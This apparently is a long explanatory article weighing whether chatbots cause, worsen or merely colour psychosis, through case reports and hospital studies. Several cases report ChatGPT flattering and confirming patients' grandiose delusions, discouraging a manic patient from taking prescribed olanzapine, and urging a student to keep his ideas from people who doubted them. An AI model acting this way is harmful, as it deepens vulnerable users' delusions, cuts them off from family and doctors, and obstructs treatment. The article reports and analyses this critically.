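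### Mania after psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine

Unlike Noah's case, the London case includes a transcript from the time of the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. At a recreational event he had taken about 10 g of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a further 5 ml of a liquid preparation, about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total.

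His partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department after he had behaved strangely for about a week, and he came willingly. He was euphoric and restless, he talked fast, and his thoughts jumped from one idea to the next. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its connection with AI. He had no hallucinations, and by then he was neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal. Blood tests were normal. He was under stress at work, had gambling debts and was still grieving a parent who had died a few years earlier.

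During that week he had talked at length with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", an attempt to make sense of the drug experience. The transcript he later gave the psychiatrists begins after he took the drugs and continues until he was in the emergency department waiting to be detained. It covers much of the period in which he became ill, but not the drug use that probably triggered the illness.

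At first he asked ChatGPT about magic mushrooms and how they could "unleash" his potential. Later he was confident about leaving his job for a career in music, said he had "cracked the code", and worried about his safety if his message spread around the world. ChatGPT told him that his brain was not fried but "finally unboxed". When he asked whether he had completed life, it congratulated him on finishing the first level of enlightenment. It also suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations.

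Some of ChatGPT's replies were cautious. It advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had changed so much that reality felt "upgraded". A cautious reader might have taken this as a polite no, but a man in a manic state was unlikely to dwell on the qualification. ChatGPT also told him that he might be at the frontier of human consciousness.

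ChatGPT's replies about his illness are more troubling. He asked what mania was, probably after he had reached the hospital. ChatGPT answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". The point about insight is roughly correct, but ChatGPT used it as a reason to think he was not manic. On examination he had little insight into his condition beyond knowing that he could not sleep. When he asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT told him that others could easily mistake an experience as intense as his for a mental health crisis.

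Here the chatbot acted as the "mirror" when an outside check could have been useful. He was asking whether he might be manic, so he had not entirely ruled it out. His partner, his friend and the doctors all thought something was wrong, but the chatbot gave him a way to discount them by suggesting that they could not see his "inner awakening".

#### Olanzapine and the "no ChatGPT" plan

The emergency doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that also treats mania. He refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. The transcript confirms that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking olanzapine and recommended supplements to support his "body's chemistry". The evidence is better here than in Noah's case because Shah and Morrin had ChatGPT's replies and knew both that the patient refused the drug and what reason he gave.

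Even so, his first refusal may have reflected a lasting dislike of olanzapine that ChatGPT encouraged. He took the drug once he was on the ward, but refused it again some weeks later in a private hospital. By then he and his family had agreed to restrict his use of ChatGPT, and doctors judged that he was able to make the decision for himself.

The doctors concluded he needed to be in hospital because his uninhibited behaviour might lead him to accidentally harm himself or others. He could not give valid consent, so they detained him under Section 2 of the Mental Health Act, which in England and Wales allows up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment. He agreed to take 5 mg of olanzapine a day. The staff also gave him sleeping tablets, occupational and music therapy, and three sessions with a psychologist.

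His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". The staff treated the chatbot much as they would harsh noise or a chaotic daily routine, as something to remove while he recovered. They had to justify the restriction because it limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. Shah and Morrin argue that it was proportionate because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use, the limit was temporary and the team kept it under review. The team also taught him about the weaknesses of medical information from AI.

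Over two weeks he began to sleep normally, spoke less urgently and became less grandiose. He went home and told the community team that he had had a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in the private hospital. At first he was still hypomanic, but he recovered over the following weeks even though he had stopped olanzapine. If he kept to the restriction, the chatbot cannot have been the only thing sustaining the episode.

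#### The patient's account and the psychiatrists' verdict

The patient wrote his own account after he recovered. He had used AI reliably at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it. During the episode he grew attached to a conversation that never had to end, because the computer could always reply, and he began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. His explanation resembles Sakata's: "Psychosis made me vulnerable, and technology amplified that vulnerability."

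The patient's account explains why a sensible adult might believe a chatbot over a doctor, which a chat log alone could not show. It is weaker evidence about what caused his psychosis. He wrote it after staff had taught him about the limitations of chatbots and the people closest to him had blamed ChatGPT, so he may have learned this interpretation as part of his treatment. He also reports that a different language model, given "the same prompt", told him to see a doctor. That comparison may be unfair to ChatGPT, since a fresh chat would not contain the days of excited conversation that ChatGPT was responding to.

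Shah and Morrin diagnosed a drug-induced manic episode with psychotic features. They call the chatbot's contribution speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause. Stress and lack of sleep could also have contributed. Only long-term follow-up could show whether the patient has bipolar disorder, in which case he might have further episodes without drugs. They also note that he could have asked ChatGPT to be supportive in a separate chat that they did not see.

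They still conclude that the chatbot was one of several interacting influences on his behaviour, his cooperation with treatment and the decline in his mental state. The evidence is strongest for its influence on his refusal of olanzapine, because he gave the chatbot's advice as a reason at the time. There is no comparable evidence that his mania would have been milder without ChatGPT, and a week of almost no sleep after a large dose of psilocybin could have made him just as ill.

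### Why the first cause may not matter

Neither patient needed a chatbot to become ill. One already believed in coded messages when he began spending his evenings with Noah, and the other had taken a large quantity of drugs. Both cases are compatible with the strongest version of Sakata's view, because a chatbot could prolong a psychosis, strengthen a delusion or keep a patient from treatment even if it played no part in starting the illness.

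Obstructing treatment is the best documented of these harms. It appears in both cases, which involved different drugs and illnesses, and the London case includes the chatbot's own words. Obstructing treatment is also likely to prolong the illness, because the patient goes without an effective medicine. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot's replies strengthened the delusions. The chatbot agrees with the patient a great deal in the London log, but nobody measured how convinced the patient was before and after reading the replies.

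This view also holds if many chatbot users would have become psychotic anyway, because they can still ask ChatGPT whether their neighbours are spying on them or whether they should take their tablets. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Shah and Morrin caution that the figure comes from automated analysis that other researchers have not reviewed. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, bad replies could do considerable harm to people who were going to be ill anyway.

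Hospital records give the view some support. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the Vanderbilt reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients. The woman whose brother had died is harder to classify because she had risk factors but no earlier psychosis.

Case reports cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good to people with psychosis. A psychiatrist is likely to write up a patient who decided against olanzapine because of a chatbot's answers, but a patient who asked the same question, was advised to speak to his doctor and did so would probably go unnoticed. The London patient got that advice when he tried another model. Delusions also harden without chatbots, and people refused antipsychotics long before chatbots existed.

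Even so, doctors can act on Sakata's view before anyone settles these questions. He suggests asking patients about AI the way doctors ask about alcohol or sleep. Shah and Morrin would ask which models a patient uses, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on work and relationships. Asking takes a few minutes, and in Noah's case the answer changed the treatment.

The view is also easier to test than the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Researchers could offer some patients a plan like the 19-year-old's alongside their usual care, give others the usual care alone, and three months later compare how many doses each group had missed and how firmly patients still held their delusions.

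## The view that a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone who was well

Sakata's view requires only that chatbots worsen the condition of people who are already ill or close to it. Some other psychiatrists argue that a chatbot can help bring on psychosis in a person who might otherwise have stayed well. Karthik Sarma told UCSF that chatbots would then be like sleep loss and certain drugs, which can have the same effect. He called this one of several theoretical possibilities.

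The view rests mainly on two published cases. Ms A, the woman whose brother had died, had never been psychotic before, but she had other psychiatric diagnoses and had lost a great deal of sleep. The stronger case is that of the Danish student with the tariff scheme, who had no psychiatric history.

### Ms A

Pierre and colleagues give no calendar dates. Ms A first fell ill while using GPT-4o and relapsed three months later, after ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so her first episode probably began between May and August of that year.

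- Three years earlier: her brother, a software engineer, died.
- Before the episode: she was 26 and worked as a medical professional. She had diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took 150 mg a day of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and 40 mg a day of methylphenidate, a stimulant. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder.
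- After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call: she began using GPT-4o. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also tried to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself.
- Another sleepless night: she gave the chatbot more details about her brother and pressed it to "unlock" information about him.
- Several hours later: she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and deluded. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. She improved on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative for sleep when she needed it.
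- Day seven: she went home without delusions. The diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.
- The following weeks: her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier medicines. She went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy and for help in working out whether a boy liked her.
- Three months after discharge: she slept little because of air travel and again believed that she was in touch with her brother. She also thought that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days.

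The chat log from the first episode contains warnings as well as encouragement. ChatGPT told the patient that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. It then listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that she could use to build an AI that sounded like him. People do build such programs, so this reply was partly true, which may have made the rest seem more believable. Later the chatbot told her that she was "at the edge of something" and that a door was waiting for her "to knock again in the right rhythm".

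She developed psychosis despite knowing the technology. She had worked with language models, though never with chatbots, and Pierre and colleagues say she firmly understood how they work.

### The Danish student

The student's doctors knew almost from the start that he used ChatGPT. He told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to it. Nobody asked him more about this, and his case came to light only because he read a newspaper.

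About six months after leaving hospital, he saw an article called "Parting with reality" in the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*. It described American cases of delusions linked to chatbots and said the newspaper had looked for Danish cases but found none. He contacted the journalist, who later interviewed the psychiatrist who had treated him. By then, the psychiatrist had read the whole chat log with the patient's consent. A second article followed, and in August 2026 the psychiatrist and Østergaard posted a medical report as a preprint, before peer review.

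He probably entered hospital between April and June 2025. The report does not give the date, but his delusions involved the American tariffs introduced that April, and he contacted the journalist later that year.

- Before the episode: he was in his twenties, was finishing a master's thesis and used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. He had close friends, a girlfriend and a good relationship with his family. But a near relative was dying, both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising regularly.
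- About three months before admission: he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked ChatGPT for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he told the newspaper.
- The next four weeks: he wrote to it more intensively and came to believe that he belonged to a secret "resistance movement" with roots in a force as old as the universe. He and ChatGPT called it "the Herd". He thought that it could predict the stock markets and so help Europe to withstand the tariffs.
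- Eight weeks before admission: on a trip, his family found him elated, unusually talkative and worried about the state of the world. Afterwards he saw a psychologist from time to time and seemed to improve slightly.
- The last week: he speeded up again. Sensing that something big was about to happen on the stock market, he spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave.
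- Admission: after he had contacted several politicians, his family took him to hospital. He agreed to enter a closed ward but became very agitated there and threw water at a doctor. The staff detained him and injected a sedative against his will.
- Day five: he left at his own request, although the staff urged him to stay. They judged that he was no longer psychotic. He later said that he still had been, but knew what to say to get out. He never took the antipsychotic they prescribed.
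- Three weeks after discharge: he had no delusions and recognised that he had been psychotic.
- Seven months after discharge: he had no symptoms and was working full time.

During the admission he kept writing to ChatGPT, which kept telling him that his ideas were real. Earlier it had urged him not to share them with people who did not understand him. The two psychiatrists found no point in the log where it treated his state as a cause for concern.

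The log also settled the diagnosis. The student's doctors had been undecided between a brief psychotic disorder and a manic episode, partly because he lacked several usual signs of mania. His smartwatch showed about eight hours' sleep on most nights, and he had not spent recklessly or shown more interest in sex. When the psychiatrist read the conversations months later, the student's grandiosity and inflated self-esteem became much clearer, and the final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. But the psychiatrist had to separate what the student felt from what ChatGPT told him, because ChatGPT wrote much of the log and its praise of his work as groundbreaking made the conversations sound grander.

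### The argument for a causal part

Neither report states its argument formally, but it is roughly this. The patient had not been psychotic before, and nothing else in the patient's life was enough to explain the illness. The delusions developed during the conversation, and in the log, the chatbot encourages them. So the chatbot was probably a cause, in the sense that the patient would not have become ill at that time without it.

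Even the Danish psychiatrists do not say that ChatGPT was the sole cause, since they allow for a "limited" disposition to illness. Pierre and colleagues are more cautious, saying that new psychosis can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use, which describes timing. But they also write that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming Ms A's delusions, unlike a television that a patient merely has delusions about.

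Sakata could accept most of this, since he thinks everyone is vulnerable to some degree. The disagreement is over how little vulnerability is enough. If a chatbot can bring on psychosis only in people who were already close to it, doctors could concentrate on patients with a history, a group that would not have included the student.

### Were they well beforehand?

The Danish psychiatrists conclude that the chatbot more likely worsened an existing mental illness in Ms A than caused a new one. They point to her depression, her ADHD and her loss of sleep before both episodes.

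This is partly a disagreement about what counts as new. Ms A's psychosis was new by the ordinary clinical standard, because she had never had a delusion or a manic episode before. Depression and ADHD are not early forms of psychosis, and most people who have them never become psychotic. The Danish psychiatrists use a stricter standard, which requires that the person had no previous mental illness of any kind, and only their own patient meets it.

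Ms A might fail even the ordinary standard if her delusion grew out of beliefs she already held. She described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking", which usually means believing that thoughts, words or rituals can influence unconnected events. Many healthy people sometimes think this way, but Ms A had a longstanding tendency to do so and asked a chatbot to use "magical realism energy" to reach her brother, so she may have been closer to psychosis to begin with than her diagnoses suggest.

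Another recent case shows that having no psychiatric history does not necessarily mean a patient was well. A woman in her early forties spent up to ten hours a day on an AI storytelling platform, which she had begun using to practise English. She developed severe insomnia, heard voices resembling her characters, and eventually injured herself while obeying them. She had never seen a psychiatrist, but the clinicians who described her also found social isolation after migration, a long habit of retreating into fantasy, and odd or suspicious personality traits. They do not claim that AI alone caused her psychosis.

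Hospital records suggest that only a minority of patients were free of symptoms beforehand. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the Vanderbilt review, reports that 17 of the 28 patients were in a first episode, but that the reviewers judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three. They must therefore have given it some other role in at least 14 of the first episodes. A first episode can go untreated for weeks or months, and a patient may start using a chatbot heavily during that time.

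The student has the cleanest history of any of these patients, but he was in his twenties, when many psychotic and manic illnesses first appear. Someone with a strong inherited tendency to bipolar disorder may have no symptoms until then. A clean family history makes such a tendency less likely but doesn't rule it out, because relatives can carry the risk without falling ill.

Later events can also change the interpretation of a first episode. The 13-year-old in Aquilina's report had her first manic episode after three months of messages to a chatbot she called "a replacement friend". Her symptoms cleared within three weeks of treatment at home. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and she received a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The chatbot could still have been a trigger, and Aquilina thinks it may have contributed. But mood disorders ran in her family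 and she had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, so she was probably at high risk of an episode sooner or later.

Seven months is too short to rule out bipolar disorder in the student, because people with it can go for years between episodes. If he becomes manic again at 30 without having used a chatbot heavily, his first episode will look much more like the start of an illness he was always likely to have. If he stays well for decades, the case for an outside trigger will be stronger, although the trigger could have been the stress of that spring.

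### Could anything else have been enough?

Ms A's psychosis had several possible causes besides the chatbot. She was grieving and had missed at least two nights' sleep. Methylphenidate occasionally causes psychosis, and venlafaxine, like other antidepressants, occasionally triggers mania. She had taken both medicines before the episode without becoming psychotic, so they are unlikely to explain it alone, but a stimulant combined with lost sleep might.

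Ms A's relapse resembles a test doctors use when they think a drug is causing a side effect. They stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, and if it returns when the patient restarts the drug, they suspect the drug more strongly. Ms A recovered in hospital and fell ill again after going back to ChatGPT. But she had also gone back to her stimulant and her antidepressant, stopped her antipsychotic and lost sleep, and any of these changes could have contributed.

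Ms A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues think that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They take this as support for the possibility that chatbots were more coincidental than causal. It does show that she could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot. It is weaker evidence about her first episode, because by the second she already had the belief about her brother, and a person may need far less encouragement to return to a delusion than to form one.

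The phrase "harder to manipulate" also suggests that during the first episode she saw herself as manipulating the chatbot to get the answers she wanted, which fits her attempts to make GPT-4o "unlock" her brother. A user can do this without realising how much of the answer is her own. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that talking to such a product is "essentially chatting with yourself". He thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause of her psychosis, but its replies could have contributed.

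Most of these explanations don't apply to the student. He took no medicines or drugs and drank only a little on social occasions, and his physical examination, blood tests and heart tracing were normal. The Danish psychiatrists contrast him with the London man in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, whose mania followed heavy drug use. The smartwatch record also makes lost sleep an unlikely cause, although his family noticed him sleeping less on the trip.

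He was still under severe strain. The Danish psychiatrists say he was "merely going through a stressful time", but this understates what they report: a dying relative, two seriously ill parents, an unfinished thesis and an injury that kept him from exercising. Their best reply is that many students live through a bad year without coming to believe that they can defend Europe's economy. That is true, but many students also upload their diaries to ChatGPT without becoming manic, so the same reasoning rules out the chatbot as a sufficient cause too.

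The argument by elimination is also weak in general, because doctors using the stress-vulnerability model do not expect to find one cause that was enough by itself. They often see a first episode with no clear trigger, or with only ordinary ones such as exams or a move away from home. If a young man had become manic in 2015 after a hard spring, his doctors would not have assumed there was an unknown extra cause. The lack of a better explanation for the student's illness is therefore weak evidence by itself that ChatGPT brought it on, and the case has to rest on what happened in the conversation.

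### Did the delusions begin in the conversation?

Pierre told Live Science that Ms A's idea of contacting her brother "only arose during the night of immersive chatbot use" and that there was "no precursor." If this is right, the log records a delusion from its beginning, which is very unusual in psychiatry. Clinicians normally meet the patient after the belief has formed and rely on what the patient and relatives remember.

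The published record leaves some doubt about whether ChatGPT started Ms A's delusion. When she first turned to GPT-4o, she was already trying to learn whether her brother had left a version of himself that she was "supposed to find". Her brother was a software engineer, so it was reasonable enough to wonder whether he had left such a program, but feeling that she was supposed to find it is closer to a delusion of reference, because it implies that someone had arranged things for her. ChatGPT probably did help turn her hope into a conviction, but she seems to have had the hope, and perhaps the first sign of illness, before she began using it.

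In the student's case, it is crucial whether the mania or the long conversations came first. If early mania led him to write to ChatGPT for hours, the conversations were a symptom, like the showers Sarma's patient took, even if they later made him worse.

The detailed account supports the Danish psychiatrists on this point. The patient uploaded his diary about three months before admission, and his family first noticed a change about four or five weeks later. At first he asked for advice on personal development, a common use of a chatbot, and the secret movement came later. The two psychiatrists say this course "aligns perfectly" with a model in which people begin with everyday questions, come to trust the chatbot and gradually drift into delusion. But other researchers built that model from press reports, and journalists had probably chosen the people in them because they followed such a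 path.

A gap of about a month is too short to rule out early mania, because relatives often miss its first weeks, when the person may simply seem cheerful and productive. The report's summary is also less favourable to this view than the detailed account. It gives eight weeks of intense use, which would have begun at about the time his family noticed a change. The dated messages could presumably show which is right.

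His diary might help even more, because it is a long record, possibly over months or years, of his thinking before he asked ChatGPT to assess him. If its last pages already describe a special mission, the illness began before the conversation did. If they contain only a worried student's thoughts about his family and thesis, it becomes much more likely that the grandiose ideas began later. The report does not describe the diary's contents.

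It would also help to know whether he or ChatGPT introduced each idea. The psychiatrists say that ChatGPT validated the delusions, encouraged him and drew connections between his thoughts and world events. Drawing connections goes beyond agreement because it gives the user new material. The published examples are ChatGPT's replies, chosen to illustrate this behavior. Readers would need to see his messages too to judge whether he proposed the resistance movement and ChatGPT adopted it, or the reverse.

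Even if a delusion developed entirely in conversation with a chatbot, the underlying illness could have arisen independently. A manic man without a chatbot may develop his theory in a notebook, and nobody would think the notebook had made him manic. ChatGPT differs from a notebook because it answers, but to show that its answers mattered, we would need to know how the illness would have gone if they had been different or absent.

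### What would have happened without ChatGPT?

The Danish psychiatrists acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened if the patient had not used ChatGPT. They say that the case "supports" a possible causal role for ChatGPT, which is reasonable. But they also say they "fully agree" with the patient that without ChatGPT "it would never have happened", which is a definite claim about something they said they do not know.

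His opinion deserves some weight. He mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department months before he read about similar cases in the newspaper, so he did not get the idea that it was involved from the press. He also recalls that the replies made him feel very special. But he cannot know from memory what he would have done with the same worries and no chatbot. By the time he gave his opinion, he had also read an article whose explanation was probably easier to accept than the start of a lifelong illness.

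The way the case emerged adds to the difficulty. Denmark has about six million people, so at the NIMH rates 900 to 6,000 of them become psychotic each year. If only one in a hundred had been writing intensively to a chatbot beforehand, there would be 9 to 60 such patients a year by coincidence alone. A newspaper article read across the country might well prompt one of them to come forward, and that person would probably have an unusually striking story. His log is still disturbing, but the existence of one such patient is no evidence that chatbots make psychosis more common.

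Paul Appelbaum, another Columbia psychiatrist, told Live Science that it can be hard to tell in a single case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging. He recommended careful timelines, and the student's log could provide an unusually good one. His family said he improved slightly after the trip and became worse again in the final week. The Danish psychiatrists' reading would become more convincing if he wrote to ChatGPT less in the better weeks and his messages increased before each decline in his mood. Early mania would be the better explanation if his mood rose before the messages increased.

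His recovery is harder to use as evidence. He got better without taking an antipsychotic, as one might expect if an outside influence had been keeping him ill. But manic episodes also end without treatment, and the report does not record when he stopped writing to ChatGPT. He seemed to improve on the ward while still using it, although he later admitted hiding his symptoms there.

On present evidence, it is plausible that ChatGPT helped make the student ill, and more plausible that it shaped the form his illness took and kept him from listening to other people. Ms A's case is better evidence that a chatbot can help form a delusion than that it can make a well person psychotic.

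In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard advised people to be very careful with chatbots if they know they are vulnerable because of their own illness or a family history of severe mental illness. The cause of the student's psychosis remains uncertain, but his case shows a problem with this advice, because he had no reason to think it applied to him. Østergaard also wanted governments to require "psychological safety tests" before companies release a chatbot. These tests would not depend on users knowing their own risk.

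## The view that the chatbot is new content for a familiar illness

Some clinicians doubt that the chatbot changed much in most of these cases. In their view, people become psychotic for the usual reasons and take the content of their delusions from the world around them, which since 2022 has included ChatGPT. In his interview with Harvard, Torous gave the example of someone developing schizophrenia who grows suspicious and starts to say that a chatbot has supernatural powers. If the family takes the chatbot away, the schizophrenia will probably go on developing.

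Nobody disputes that chatbots have given delusions new content. Sceptics claim that chatbots have added nothing else, so the illness would have started at about the same time and been about as severe without them. Few people say this about every patient, and Torous does not. But it is a sensible starting point, because new machines have kept appearing in people's delusions for two centuries.

### From the air loom to the hacked phone

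*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history in 1810 with James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, by the philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026), adds a patient from 1885 who believed that his tormentors used a special machine to put disturbing images into his head. In a 1919 paper, the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who believed in such "influencing machines" and imagined them built from the most advanced technology of the day.

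Hospital records show the same thing on a larger scale. In Slovenian records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of outside influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. American records from 1913 to 1999 show a rise in delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar. Doctors reported an internet delusion in 1997, and several later described patients with internet delusions who knew nothing about the internet or computers. Those patients are particularly useful to the sceptics because using the internet cannot have made them ill, so they must have picked up the idea of it from other people or the news.

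The best recent figures come from a study by Burns and colleagues (2025), which Bokhari and colleagues summarise. Burns's team read the treatment notes of 228 adults who attended an intensive outpatient programme for psychosis between 2016 and 2024. Of these adults, 201 had delusions, and 104 of those (52 per cent) mentioned new technology when describing them. They spoke of hacked devices and coded messages on social media. Sometimes the fear began with a routine event, such as a Wi-Fi router resetting itself or an app changing its logo.

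The odds that a patient would have such a delusion rose by about 15 per cent with each later year of admission. At that rate, if 40 per cent of patients had such delusions at the start, about 64 per cent would seven years later. The data are compatible with a yearly rise in the odds of anywhere from 1 to 31 per cent. The increase may also simply reflect staff asking about phones and social media more often over time.

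Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so the rise reflects a change in what delusions were about, not in how many people had them. Most of the rise came before chatbots were widely used, so some increase in delusions about AI was likely by 2025 even if chatbots harmed nobody.

A member of the group behind an early case series on internet delusions wrote in Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005) that technology-related delusions would probably become more common as the use of technology grew. That prediction was correct, though not very risky. Bokhari and colleagues admit that the theory can become circular, because its supporters can count any delusion about any new device in its favour. They would like researchers to predict which themes will appear and disappear with each technology.

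The delusions about machines in the older literature are mostly persecutory, and the machine usually belongs to an enemy. The reported chatbot delusions are mostly grandiose, and the chatbot tends to be a friend. Sceptics who see the chatbot as new content for a familiar illness have trouble explaining this difference, unless it arises because journalists prefer to report grandiose cases.

### The wave that Torous expected

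Torous specialises in treating psychosis and runs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. When he began reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, he expected a wave of patients in his clinic. In April 2026 he said the wave had never come. He said his colleagues generally agreed that people were not coming to hospital saying that AI had caused their illness.

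Because so many people use chatbots, Nielsen and Osler would expect far more cases than anyone has seen if talking to one could make well people psychotic.

Both arguments count against a large effect but not a small one. At the NIMH rates, a city of a million people has between 150 and 1,000 new cases of psychosis a year. If chatbots raised that by 2 per cent, the extra 3 to 20 patients would be divided among several hospitals and clinics, and even an experienced psychiatrist would not notice the increase.

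Patients are also unlikely to blame the chatbot unprompted. A man who thinks ChatGPT has shown him the true nature of reality has no complaint about it, and the 19-year-old with "Noah" kept his conversations secret from his doctors. The Danish student did mention ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody followed it up.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt had a different impression. According to Psychiatric News, they began searching the records after seeing more patients arrive with AI-related delusions. Torous and the Vanderbilt clinicians could both be right, because the team found about one case a month across the entire medical centre since the release of GPT-4o, a rate that some doctors would notice and others would not.

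Torous accepts that chatbots could make psychosis worse. In *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?*, Keshavan, Torous and Yassin (2026) suggest several ways this could happen, according to a summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*. A chatbot may replace human company, confirm what the user already believes, supply false information and encourage the user to think it has a will of its own. Torous is sceptical mainly about whether chatbots act as a catalyst for psychosis and about how often any of this happens.

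### How Vanderbilt used the four roles

Flathers, Roux and Torous published their four roles (catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object) in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Flathers is a computer scientist and Roux sits on a patients' advisory board. The Vanderbilt reviewers sorted patients into the roles from that paper. Their results therefore show that two people reading the notes could usually agree on which role to assign, but not that these four are the right categories.

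The definitions of "catalyst" and "amplifier" also shifted slightly between sources, in a way that matters for first episodes. In the Harvard interview, a catalyst triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, while an amplifier worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a catalyst acts on "previously healthy individuals" and an amplifier worsens existing symptoms. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarises the amplifier role as reinforcing the early signs that come before a full episode, which is closer to Vanderbilt's definition.

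Suppose a student has been uneasy and suspicious for three weeks, has never seen a psychiatrist, and becomes openly psychotic after two weeks of using a chatbot. She has no documented history, so she does not fit the interview's description of an amplifier case, and one could easily call the chatbot a catalyst. The Vanderbilt reviewers would call it an amplifier. Ms A, who had depression but had never been psychotic, could likewise be a catalyst case for Torous but not for the Vanderbilt reviewers. Their finding of only three catalyst cases is therefore weaker support than it seems for Torous's remark that such cases are very rare.

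The Vanderbilt reviewers put no patients in the co-author group. They had doctors' notes but no chat logs, which are usually the only record of who contributed what to a delusion. They also assigned the chatbot only one role in each patient's case, although it can easily have two.

The reviewers chose the object role, which comes closest to the sceptical view, for 6 of the 28 patients. Another 28 patients had AI-themed delusions but no recorded chatbot use, though some of them may have used a chatbot without telling anybody. The rest are like the people in earlier years who had delusions about the internet without ever going online.

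### Delusions without the rest of psychosis

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 cases reported in the press. He told *Scientific American*, in "Truth, Romance and the Divine", that the people had clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a longer-lasting illness such as schizophrenia. His later paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* accordingly refers to "associated delusions" rather than psychosis.

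Press reports are a poor guide to whether someone had only delusions. A reporter can see delusions in a chat log but may never learn, even from interviewing a spouse, that the person was also hearing voices. None of the 28 patients whom doctors examined at Vanderbilt had delusional disorder. Seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder and eight had a psychosis that their doctors had not yet classified. The other six had brief psychotic disorder, psychotic depression, a short-lived form of schizophrenia or a drug-induced psychosis.

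Nielsen and Osler suggest, only as a hypothesis, that many of the cases reported in the press may be what French psychiatrists traditionally called *bouffée délirante*, a sudden burst of delusions that lasts for days or weeks and is followed by a good recovery. This would fit the sceptics' view, because such episodes can begin with no apparent trigger, and a doctor who knows this will be less tempted to treat the chatbot as the cause.

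The range of diagnoses is also the best argument against treating "AI psychosis" as a syndrome, a set of symptoms that belong together. Nielsen and Osler use an old distinction between the form of an experience and its content. The belief that the neighbours are spying, for example, is content, and it can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which doctors treat quite differently. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI makes about as much sense as grouping them because their delusions involve neighbours. They find terms that emphasise causation, such as "AI-induced psychosis", little better than "job loss psychosis".

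They also worry that the label will spread to people who are not psychotic. One definition they criticise covers any psychological or psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense use of AI, so it would include an anxious person who starts to sleep badly. Believing that a chatbot is conscious is not good evidence of illness by itself, because many people share the belief. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) cites polling in which about 10 per cent of adults thought that AI was already conscious. People who believe this, or who have fallen in love with a chatbot, may avoid asking for help if they expect a doctor to call them psychotic.

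Torous has the more practical complaint that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved at all, and that this obscures any cases in which AI-induced psychosis may be real.

Nielsen and Osler do see one reason to keep the name: it puts pressure on AI companies. But they are not very hopeful that the pressure will work. OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable after public criticism, then made it friendlier again within weeks because users complained.

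The case against a new syndrome is strong, but it does not settle whether chatbots cause harm. Doctors have no separate diagnosis for psychosis after lost sleep, for example, but they still advise patients with bipolar disorder to get enough sleep. Hudon and Stip similarly do not regard AI psychosis as a new disease, but they think the chatbot can be a new source of stress for people who are already vulnerable.

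### A man targeted by "unseen forces"

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient who talked about almost nothing but AI, although his illness could be explained without it. Mr A, a 41-year-old who did freelance work involving AI, had a history of anxiety and of psychosis brought on by cannabis and anabolic steroids.

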